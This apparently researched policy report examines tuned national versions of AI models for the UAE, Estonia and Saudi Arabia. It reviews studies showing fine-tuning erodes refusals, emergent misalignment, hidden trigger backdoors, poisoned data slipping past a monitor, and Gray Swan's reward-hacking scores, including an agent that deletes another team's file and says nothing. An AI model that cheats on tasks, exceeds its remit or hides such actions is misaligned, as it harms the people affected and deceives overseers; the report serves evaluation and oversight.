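People will also argue over what counts as a fact. An Emirati official might reject a human rights group's findings about migrant workers, but would find it much harder to deny that the group published them. The graders' list should therefore include whether the answer mentions the criticism and attributes it to the group.

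Outsiders can test consumer ChatGPT without anyone's cooperation. Someone in Abu Dhabi and someone in London could choose the same model, turn off memory and ask the same 100 questions ten times each, because answers vary between attempts. If a fact appears in nine of the ten London answers and none of the Abu Dhabi answers, OpenAI has probably removed it for the UAE, and those answers should carry a notice.

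Testing the government version with the same method would require accounts that only the government and the two companies can provide. The question-and-answer tests don't require the model's weights or a version with reduced safeguards, so a university with 20 guest accounts could run them without learning OpenAI's secrets. The government would have to risk an embarrassing result, and it could reasonably bar the testers from its files.

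The red-line tests would still be necessary if the released model had already passed them, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

### The Estonian pilot

OpenAI's policy names only one localized version, a pilot of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching approaches. OpenAI says it is also exploring pilots with other countries. It does not name the UAE, although OpenAI officials confirmed the Emirati project to Semafor that day.

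The Estonian version is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to institutions. Estonian students may also be outside the consumer promises, if OpenAI treats a school's subscription like a ministry's. But the national curriculum is public, so a teacher can look for changes by comparing the chatbot's answers with it. If Semafor's source is right, the UAE hopes its version will follow the government's political line, but there is no published text to compare those answers with.

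Estonia's version could have political problems as well. A history curriculum reflects positions, for example on the Soviet period, and Estonia has a large Russian-speaking minority. A good test would be to ask it the same history questions in Estonian and Russian and check whether the answers differ in substance.

### The dispute over an official line

OpenAI argues that few countries can build a frontier model, and that governments keep asking for more than a translation: they want systems that speak with local accents, respect local law and reflect local values. The case for adapting the language is very strong. An official who writes in Emirati Arabic should get answers as good as those an American gets in English, and this requires no censorship.

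The legal argument is more mixed. Albergotti points out that Facebook, Google and Apple have long had to remove content to operate in some countries. If OpenAI refused to do the same, it might have to leave, and residents would also lose the uncensored parts of ChatGPT. A visible notice also makes OpenAI's approach better than silent removal, but a company that complies with a repressive law still helps enforce it.

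Critics think a ChatGPT tuned for the UAE government conflicts with OpenAI's talk of "democratic AI". The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"* notes that OpenAI presents itself as the alternative to Chinese systems such as DeepSeek, which operate under Beijing's content restrictions. An OpenAI model that gave the Emirati monarchy's view could be criticized for the same reason. CAISI has already examined DeepSeek's models for censorship. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects because people use generated text everywhere, but it does not measure those effects.

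A press officer who wants a speech defending a policy can legitimately use a model that knows the government's position, and the released model would write that speech anyway, since OpenAI wants its models to argue for almost any side on request. The tuning becomes a problem when an official asks for a neutral briefing and gets the government's position without knowing it. A minister who reads that economists broadly support a hiring quota, because the model left out those who don't, will make a worse decision. So the government has its own reasons to want a balanced model, at least for internal use.

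OpenAI defends leaving such choices to developers by arguing that those who impose overly restrictive rules will be "less competitive in an open market". This argument works for a shopping assistant, whose users can switch to another, but not for a ministry, which has no competitors and whose staff use the tools it gives them.

OpenAI also has money at stake. Abu Dhabi's MGX bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking a huge new funding round with help from Middle Eastern investors when it signed the November agreements. These financial ties are a good reason to want someone other than OpenAI to check whether it relaxes its rules for the UAE, though they don't prove that it would.

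A refusal by OpenAI might not achieve much, because the UAE government could train its political line into a model of its own without asking any American company. Amrani (2026), who shared Semafor's story online, found it odd that the UAE wasn't relying on its own models, even if they were less advanced. The country is still developing them. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) covered one in October: Jais 3, which Inception42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university designed to master Arabic dialects. But the government couldn't call its own model ChatGPT, a name that might lead people to expect the same neutral answers they get at home. If OpenAI does supply a version tuned for the government, a line at the top of the screen saying that the assistant presents the government's position would remove much of the deception, though not the censorship.

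## What fine-tuning does to earlier safety results

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if every training example is harmless, and tuning on one subject can change the model's answers on others. It has had much less effect on the upper limit of what a model can do. A developer's results from dangerous-capability tests are therefore the most likely to hold for a tuned variant, such as the one OpenAI was making for the UAE government. Tests of refusals, honesty and political balance need to be repeated on the variant.

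### Why a narrow change spreads

A model uses the same weights to refuse requests as to answer them, and fine-tuning adjusts those weights to make the answers in the training examples more likely. Training on a ministry's old replies about work permits doesn't reward the model for refusing to help with a cyberattack, so an adjustment that improves the permit answers can accidentally weaken those refusals.

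Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior well outside the task it is trained on. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues reproduced it under many other conditions, including in models trained to reason before they answer. According to a review of this research in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), different kinds of bad training data tend to produce a similar change inside the model.

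*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) suggests that this happens because becoming generally malicious reduces the model's errors on the training examples more than learning one bad habit does, and is also more stable. The researchers could produce the narrow change only by adding a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

Further training can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment with about 200 harmless examples.

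### Harmless examples, weaker refusals

In the classic experiment, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had recently begun to let customers fine-tune, and a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama-2. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after the tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers graded 5, the most harmful.

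| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning consistently weakened refusals more in some categories, including malware, fraud and political campaigning, than in others. A test that covers only weapons could therefore miss much of the effect.

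The researchers also tried adding examples of refusals to the training data. With 250 of them in the Alpaca mix, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer 21.8% of the time, compared with 31.8% without them. The lower rate was still about four times the original model's, and using 1,000 examples did not reduce it further.

Hostile customers could do far more harm. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate to 88.8%. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI their results before publication, so the company may since have fixed some of these weaknesses.

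Fine-tuning can also make a model safer when that is its purpose. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents working as researchers had found tuning methods that reduced ten kinds of alignment failure while largely preserving the model's abilities. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

### Tuning for a language or a country

A Gulf government's most obvious reason to tune a model is to improve its Arabic. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues tested how this kind of training affects refusals in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026). They wrote 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English, translated them into eight other languages, and used them to tune six small open-weight models. They evaluated 357 models across all their settings. They gave each one 440 harmful requests in English and, if it had been tuned in another language,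 the same requests in that language.

Fine-tuning increased compliance with harmful requests in some tests and reduced it in others. After tuning in Portuguese, Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. When tested in English, the variants of this model tuned in other languages generally complied with fewer. A tester who worked only in English could easily have concluded that the tuning had made the model safer.

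The 1-billion-weight Gemma got worse in both languages after tuning in Portuguese. Its compliance rose from 30.2% to 72.0% in English and from 17.7% to 60.3% in Portuguese. With gentler training settings, it rose only to 36.8% in English and 42.5% in Portuguese.

Some models became less compliant after fine-tuning, which isn't always an improvement. The smallest, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied with 42.3% of harmful requests in Hindi before tuning in Hindi and 4.8% afterward. But it also complied with fewer harmless requests, so it had probably just become a worse model. General ability scores were a poor guide to safety across the six models, since compliance with harmful requests sometimes rose when ability rose and sometimes when it fell.

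Arabic wasn't one of the nine languages, so the study doesn't show what would happen to a model tuned on Emirati Arabic. It's still a good reason to test such a model in Emirati Arabic as well as English. Some of the prompts should mix the two. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites an experiment in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 40% of the time.

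*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 with two models that other organizations had built from it, one for Thailand and one for the Nordic countries. Attempts to get the original model to answer requests it would normally refuse succeeded 15.6% of the time, and they succeeded about two to three times as often with the Thai and Nordic models.

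That comparison used only ten harmful requests, each disguised in 75 ways, so another ten might have given a different ratio. The Thai and Nordic teams had also done much more training than a typical customer would, and neither had documented any safety measures. Their training may have weakened Meta's safeguards, or they may not have added enough of their own, but a government that buys the result has the same problem in either case.

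The national versions weren't clearly better than Llama 3 in the languages they were tuned for. Native speakers rated the Thai version's fluency in Thai at 3.0 out of 5, against 1.0 for Llama 3, but it scored 45.8% on a Thai knowledge exam, slightly below Llama 3's 47.1%. The Nordic version did worse than Llama 3 on both measures in Norwegian. GPT-4o, which nobody had tuned for either country, scored 72.7% on the Thai exam and 95.1% on the Norwegian one.

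### Tuning toward a political view

Models can be deliberately tuned to adopt distinct political ideologies, as *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) found, but the side effects of tuning are harder to control.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics. One version of the answers leaned right, another leaned left and a third was balanced. All three were written in dry academic prose and passed OpenAI's screening of training data. The researchers then asked the tuned models about subjects the training hadn't covered, such as criminal justice and the environment, and an AI judge placed each answer on a political scale from 0 to 1.

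The right-leaning economics answers moved the model 0.186 to the right on average across those other subjects, and the left-leaning ones moved it 0.168 to the left. Even the balanced set moved it to the right of the original. The model's score on a standard mathematics test stayed within one percentage point, so a customer who checked only general ability would have missed the political shift.

A more ordinary dataset had almost as large an effect, moving the model 0.152 to the left. It contained fifty answers about hiring, performance reviews and office conflicts, written in the style of a human resources consultant who stresses systemic causes. A ministry could easily put together a similar dataset without thinking of it as political.

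The tone of training data alone can make a model less willing to correct people. Researchers rewrote 100 accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine and kept the facts the same. After a model was trained on them, its score for pushing back against users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. This finding is especially relevant to a government that wants a warmer or more deferential assistant.

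Adding an equal amount of general training data reduced both models' shifts, but unevenly. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift, while the right-leaning one stayed significantly shifted on only two of ten subjects.

Graham and colleagues also tried putting five of the training examples into the original model's instructions instead of fine-tuning it. This produced most of the shift that fine-tuning caused on economics, but much less of the shift on other subjects. A government that only wants an assistant to explain its economic policy could therefore write better instructions instead of fine-tuning the model. The study didn't test a government's official line or any Arabic text, so the size of the effect in an Emirati variant is unknown.

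### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing the two gpt-oss models, OpenAI did harmful fine-tuning on the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking, where it practiced on 264 challenges.

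Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. The released model scored zero on one set of long questions about making biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the tuned version scored above the experts' baseline. The tuned version stayed below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill. It beat OpenAI's o3 on only one of the company's own biology tests, by one point, and o3 was below the level OpenAI classes as "High" risk.

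The hacking results barely changed. The tuned model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it got hints. The original model hadn't been refusing these tasks, so there was no hidden ability for the training to uncover. Most of the original's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

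A deliberate and expensive attempt added so little hacking ability that fine-tuning on a few thousand replies about permits is very unlikely to add more. But the released model's score of zero in biology measured only its refusals, which fine-tuning removed.

Even a limit measured without refusals goes out of date. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used little training data and simple tools, and an attacker in late 2026 has better tools.

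### Why checking the training data isn't enough

Inspecting the training examples is not a reliable substitute for retesting the model, because harmful data can pass inspection. Graham and colleagues' data passed OpenAI's screening, and in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) got past a stricter check at Anthropic. They asked a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to one that Anthropic uses. Claude could practice against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly through fiction and role-play. The test favored the attacker and involved only one of several defenses, and few ministries face an attacker like that.

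More surprisingly, two batches of data that are each harmless can be harmful when combined. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone, which contained no German, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

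In the first training set, the name and the task always appear together, so the training can't separate their effects. The clean lists provide the contrast. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a formula for L, the share of the hidden behavior that the model picks up:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of bad examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%.

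The effect was weaker for harmful behavior. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a grading system, each paired with an instruction to do so. When given that instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%, close to the untrained model's level.

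A government's data could have a similar structure by accident. For example, one department's old replies could be misleading and all carry its letterhead, and a contractor could mix them with good replies from other departments. The model might then learn to mislead only when that letterhead is present, and a test without the letterhead would miss the problem. But the researchers designed their bad data deliberately, and they tested only two small models and a small image classifier. Nobody knows how often this happens in practice.

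Qi and colleagues had already deliberately fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to become less safe when a request included three secret words. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without those words, and to 63.3% of the same requests with them.

### How far small models stand in for commercial ones

Most of these experiments used models with 0.6 billion to 12 billion weights, because researchers can afford to tune hundreds of models that small. The main commercial exceptions are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, all well behind the models that OpenAI offers in the UAE today.

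Larger models aren't reliably safer to fine-tune. Hawkins and colleagues saw smaller changes in their 3- and 4-billion-weight models than in the tiny ones. But *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with up to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones were significantly more likely to learn harmful behavior from a little bad data. The political shift in GPT-4.1 was also roughly two to five times as large as in a 12-billion-weight Gemma. These findings may be compatible, since harmless training could weaken a larger model's refusals less, while slanted or harmful data could still change its behavior faster.

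Most of these experiments also tested the model alone, without a commercial system's filters, which might still block malware that a tuned variant writes. The results from small models are therefore good evidence that an effect exists and is worth testing for, but they give little indication of how large it would be in a finished government system.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Testers have to compare the original and fine-tuned models after the tuning, because examining the original more carefully beforehand can't replace the retest. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that two models can give the same answers to every question and still change differently in the next round of training. The researchers built a model that became misaligned after a single harmless training step, though they don't claim that ordinary training often produces such a model.

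Small changes take a lot of questions to detect. Suppose the released model fails 1% of the time and the tuned variant fails 2% of the time, where a failure could be a harmful answer or a wrong rule. In a service that handles 50,000 cases, that is 500 extra failures. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good, and an 80% chance of noticing if they differ by this much. The number of questions needed for each version is

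n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Putting in 0.01 and 0.02 gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 questions per version.

Qi and colleagues' 330 requests were more than enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. But if the rate starts at 1%, it has to reach about 4.6% before a test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting the change. A ministry that runs 330 questions and finds no significant difference can't rule out that the failure rate has doubled.

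The tester can save work by sending the same questions to both versions and looking only at those where the results differ. In the best case, the tuned variant fails every question that the original failed plus another 1%, and about 800 questions are enough. In practice, the two versions will fail on partly different questions, so the number needed will be between 800 and the number needed without shared questions.

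Each language needs its own test. Testing a model before and after fine-tuning, with 2,300 questions in Arabic and 2,300 in English each time, produces about 9,200 answers. Grading them at one a minute would take one person roughly four weeks, or much less if a second model does the first round of grading.

### Three ways to make a national version

A government can ask the developer to fine-tune the model, do it itself through the developer's online service, or have a local laboratory fine-tune open weights. Who can retest the model depends on the arrangement.

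| Who tunes the model | Who can repeat the developer's tests | What the government can test alone |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer and anyone it admits | The variant's answers |
| The customer, through the developer's service | The developer and anyone it admits | The variant's answers and the training data |
| A local laboratory, using open weights | The laboratory, and anyone else if it publishes the new weights | Everything the laboratory shares |

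A developer that fine-tunes a model should also have to retest it, because it chose the tuning method and can run the tuned variant with its safeguards removed. OpenAI's promise to evaluate "new models" may not cover a tuned variant, but a government could require in its contract the refusal and balance results for both the original and tuned versions in each official language.

Gaps in responsibility are most likely when customers fine-tune a model with their own data. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains and runs the variant without handing over the weights. The ministry may assume that OpenAI has checked the result, while OpenAI may have checked only the examples. Qi and colleagues recommended automatically testing every tuned variant with harmful requests and withholding any that fail. Only the developer can make that compulsory. The customer still has to test for accuracy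 and slant, because OpenAI can't be expected to know the rules on Emirati work permits.

A local laboratory has the most freedom to test its variant, but also the most work to do. It can fine-tune the variant again to look for hidden abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, without anyone's permission. CAISI could run its own tests if the laboratory published the weights. But the laboratory loses whatever filters and monitoring the original developer ran on the developer's servers, so nobody else will catch what it misses. *IndoSafety* (2025) has a sensible design for such a laboratory to copy. It tuned a regional model on safety examples, tested the model's safety in Indonesian languages, and then ran a range of Indonesian benchmarks to check whether the tuning had damaged its other abilities.

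### When the rules call for a retest

Developers' rules on retesting focus on severe risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers major changes in how the company deploys a model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if they make earlier risk reports unreliable. It also covers updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in ability. For open weights, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that a rigorous assessment should include the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model. A variant that answers political questions less fairly wouldn't trigger any of this.

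Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

Government tuning would very rarely come close to the threshold. Suppose the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which makes the threshold equivalent to about 5 trillion. If a ministry tunes all the model's weights on 5,000 replies of 300 tokens each, with three passes through the data, it trains on 4.5 million tokens, roughly a millionth of the threshold.

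The guideline is reasonable for deciding who should take on a model provider's paperwork, but it would be a bad rule for when to retest. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's politics with only 50 examples. Hawkins and colleagues found that the amount of internal change was a poor guide to safety. In five of their six models, tuning in English changed the internals most, yet it often left refusals closest to their original level. EU law doesn't bind a ministry in Abu Dhabi that uses the model at home, but if the UAE wrote its own rule for retesting, any change to the weights would be a better trigger than a share of computing power.

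### Which earlier results to trust

Limits on capability carry over best to fine-tuned models, provided that the developer measured them on a version that didn't refuse. OpenAI's hacking results support this most strongly, because its researchers were trying to push the model past its limit. The biology results are more mixed, because extra training and a better browser did add some ability. Tuning can also make a model less able. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false claims about food safety, its mathematics score fell by 16 percentage points. An earlier capability result is therefore a better guide to the worst a tuned model could do than to how well it will do its job.

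A model's refusals of harmful requests often don't survive fine-tuning. The evidence for this is much stronger than for anything else here, since it covers several model families, many languages and two commercial generations of harmful-request tests and tuning services. There are exceptions, such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, which hardly changed in English after tuning in English. But nobody could have predicted which combinations of model and language would be safe, so a ministry can't assume that its own will be.

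Political balance probably carries over just as badly, although the best evidence comes from one study of one commercial model. There is even less evidence on honesty. The wellness-magazine result and emergent misalignment both suggest that tuning can make a model less truthful without anyone intending it, but neither experiment used the kind of data a ministry would supply. A government could fill part of that gap with little effort by giving its tuned assistant a few hundred false statements about the government's own regulations and counting how often the assistant agrees.

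## Grok and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia

In November 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI agreed to deploy its Grok models across Saudi Arabia with HUMAIN, the AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. CAISI announced its testing agreement with xAI almost six months later, so the main published evidence on Grok's safety at the time of the deal came from xAI. Outsiders have since published their own tests, and Grok did poorly on some of them. But these tests used the released models in artificial settings, so a Saudi ministry can't learn from them how well its own service will work.

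### The agreement

HUMAIN (2025) announced on November 19 that it had signed a framework agreement with xAI, a basis for later contracts, at an investment forum in Washington. xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025) describes Grok as a "unified national AI layer" that would supply "every public and private entity" with decision-making capabilities. Grok would become part of HUMAIN ONE, HUMAIN's AI agent platform for government and business. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang Announce Supercomputing Projects and Advanced Technologies* (2025) also lists a nationwide deployment of Grok.

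xAI didn't name a ministry that would use Grok, mention a version tuned for the kingdom or describe any testing. A ministry may still be using Grok through HUMAIN ONE, since agencies don't always announce which model is behind a tool. HUMAIN could adapt Grok to Saudi rules with instructions and documents alone. It also has an Arabic model of its own, ALLaM, so it has less need than most customers to fine-tune Grok for the language.

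HUMAIN is also an investor in Grok's developer, xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI. In February 2026, HUMAIN announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought the business, and that its stake had become SpaceX shares. HUMAIN is well placed to test Grok in Saudi services, but a bad result could hurt it as an investor, as xAI's partner and as Grok's planned host.

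### What HUMAIN had built by late 2026

The agreement included a 500-megawatt data center for xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that it would use Nvidia chips. The project would roughly double Saudi Arabia's total data center capacity, which was 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to official figures cited in Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026). Musk said the first phase would be 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

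A year later, in October 2026, HUMAIN announced up to 84 megawatts of new capacity with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The customer could be xAI, since 50 megawatts is close to the figure above, but that is weak evidence. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) put the expansion at about 27,000 chips, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026.

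HUMAIN's other projects were also at an early stage. It had begun work with the developer DataVolt on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The first customer for its campus at Neom was the cloud company Nebius, not xAI, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). On November 8, HUMAIN signed two loan agreements worth up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the larger loan pays for grid connections for up to 1 gigawatt, while the smaller one buys chips for about 25 megawatts.

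None of these reports describes a working xAI data center in Saudi Arabia. Saudi agencies can use Grok without one because SpaceXAI also sells access over the internet. A local site would mainly affect where the agencies' data goes and who controls the machines.

The US government still has leverage over HUMAIN's access to chips. Hancock quotes an analyst who notes that Saudi Arabia lacks the export status the UAE gained in July 2026. US officials could require tests of the models as a condition of a future license.

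### HUMAIN's other American suppliers

HUMAIN has partners besides xAI. On the same visit to Washington, it announced a plan with Amazon and Nvidia to put 150,000 chips in a new "AI Zone" in Riyadh, according to Fortune (2025). ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026) reported that Amazon is also building its own $5.3 billion cloud region in the kingdom, due to open in December 2026. Amazon's cloud service sells models from several developers, including Anthropic, so the region could give Saudi agencies another way to get American models. But Amazon may not run all of these models inside the country, and the selection may change, as OpenAI's list for the UAE has.

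OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are the easiest for HUMAIN to test. In August 2025, HUMAIN and Groq, an American chip company unrelated to Grok, began offering them the day OpenAI released them. HUMAIN would need SpaceXAI's permission to test a closed Grok model as thoroughly.

### What xAI had published before the deal

xAI's safety record was under attack in the months before the agreement. On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on Musk's social network X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed a software update in the system around the model, which it said was independent of the model itself. If that is right, a test of the model alone would have missed the fault, and so would a Saudi buyer who relied on one.

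xAI released Grok 4 the next day without a published safety report. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, wrote that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders had no results to check until August, when xAI published a model card (a summary of a model's safety tests) and an updated risk management framework.

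The framework addresses the risks of malicious use and loss of control over an AI system. For malicious use, xAI planned to test a model's ability to answer questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, and to release it only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. For loss of control, xAI used the MASK benchmark, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives to neutral questions. xAI's limit was a dishonesty rate below one in two.

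That second limit is very generous. xAI released Grok 4.1 on November 17, two days before the Saudi announcement, and its model card reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 49% when the model reasons before answering. Grok 4.1 therefore passed by one percentage point and did worse than Grok 4, which scored 43%. MASK uses situations designed to elicit lies, so the figure doesn't mean that Grok lies in half of its ordinary answers. But a pass still shouldn't reassure a ministry that wants an assistant to report honestly on a failing project.

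Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk from a misaligned model. xAI had written in the framework that it planned to add limits based on other benchmarks. Those limits would address only part of his objection, because he also thought benchmark scores were a poor way to manage this risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), published in the month of the deal, describes what eight developers tested before release and includes Grok 4. A Saudi official could have used it to compare xAI's methods with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. But the institute compared the developers' own tests and didn't rerun them.

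### Outside tests after the deal

Within two months, Chen, Wu and other academics (2026) had tested Grok 4.1 Fast in a combined safety evaluation with six other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They wanted a single comparison to replace scattered tests that each covered one type of input or one kind of attack. With an ordinary user's access, university researchers can run this kind of evaluation, but they can't test what a model could do without its safeguards.

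CAISI's agreement filled that gap in principle from May 2026. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models, and Grok 4.5 was among the weaker ones.

SpaceXAI says it has since replaced its safeguards. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), its September announcement, calls the model the strongest the company has tested on refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. It reports that Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky requests on HackerBench, SpaceXAI's own benchmark. The announcement doesn't mention CAISI, though CAISI may well have tested the model without either organization publicizing it.

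Grok 4.7 also has a new base model, which is larger than Grok 4.6's. Test results for an earlier Grok are therefore a poor guide to Grok 4.7, which could do better or worse. A Saudi agency that started with Grok 4.1 and always moved to the newest version would have changed models several times in ten months.

### What Gray Swan measured

The clearest public evidence of a gap between suppliers comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the American security start-up launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. Gray Swan gives an AI agent an ordinary job in each of 25 scenarios, measures the share of runs in which it cheats, and averages the rates.

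Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, also reports that only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok, at 62.8%. TechCrunch asked SpaceXAI for comment, but the article includes no reply.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the jobs, in which Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Other forms of cheating include tampering with the program that scores the work.

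The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Such a small set leaves a wide margin of error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. With 25 scenarios, Grok's margin should be at most about 20 percentage points either way, which would happen if it always cheated in about half of them and never in the rest. Even then, the bottom of its range would be around 31%, far above Astra's 0.8%, so chance can't explain the gap between them, though it might explain why Grok did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

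Gray Swan funds its own public tests under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant when OpenAI's models take the top four places. This doesn't justify dismissing the results, because Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, and Google's newest models beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's in its test of hidden malicious instructions.

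Other AI models cheat too. Every frontier model that Britain's AI Security Institute examined tried to cheat on hacking tests, The Decoder reported. The institute concluded that this behavior depends substantially on training methods, as well as on a model's ability. SpaceXAI could therefore probably make the next Grok cheat much less by changing its training, though a change could also make it cheat more.

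### Why the score doesn't predict a Saudi service

An agent can cheat only if its task allows a shortcut. An agent told to clear a backlog of 500 permit applications by evening could mark them complete without reading them, while a model that extracts dates from certificates has few such opportunities. Gray Swan's scenarios presumably all allow a shortcut, since otherwise there would be no cheating to measure, but it is unknown what share of a ministry's tasks allow one.

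Suppose a ministry handles 50,000 cases a year and is choosing between two models. Model A cheats as often as Grok 4.7 when it can, and model B as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra. But A makes honest mistakes in 3% of cases and B in 5%. (The error rates are invented.) If no case has both problems, the yearly total depends on how many cases offer a shortcut:

| Cases that offer a shortcut | Bad results with model A | Bad results with model B |
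|---|---|---|
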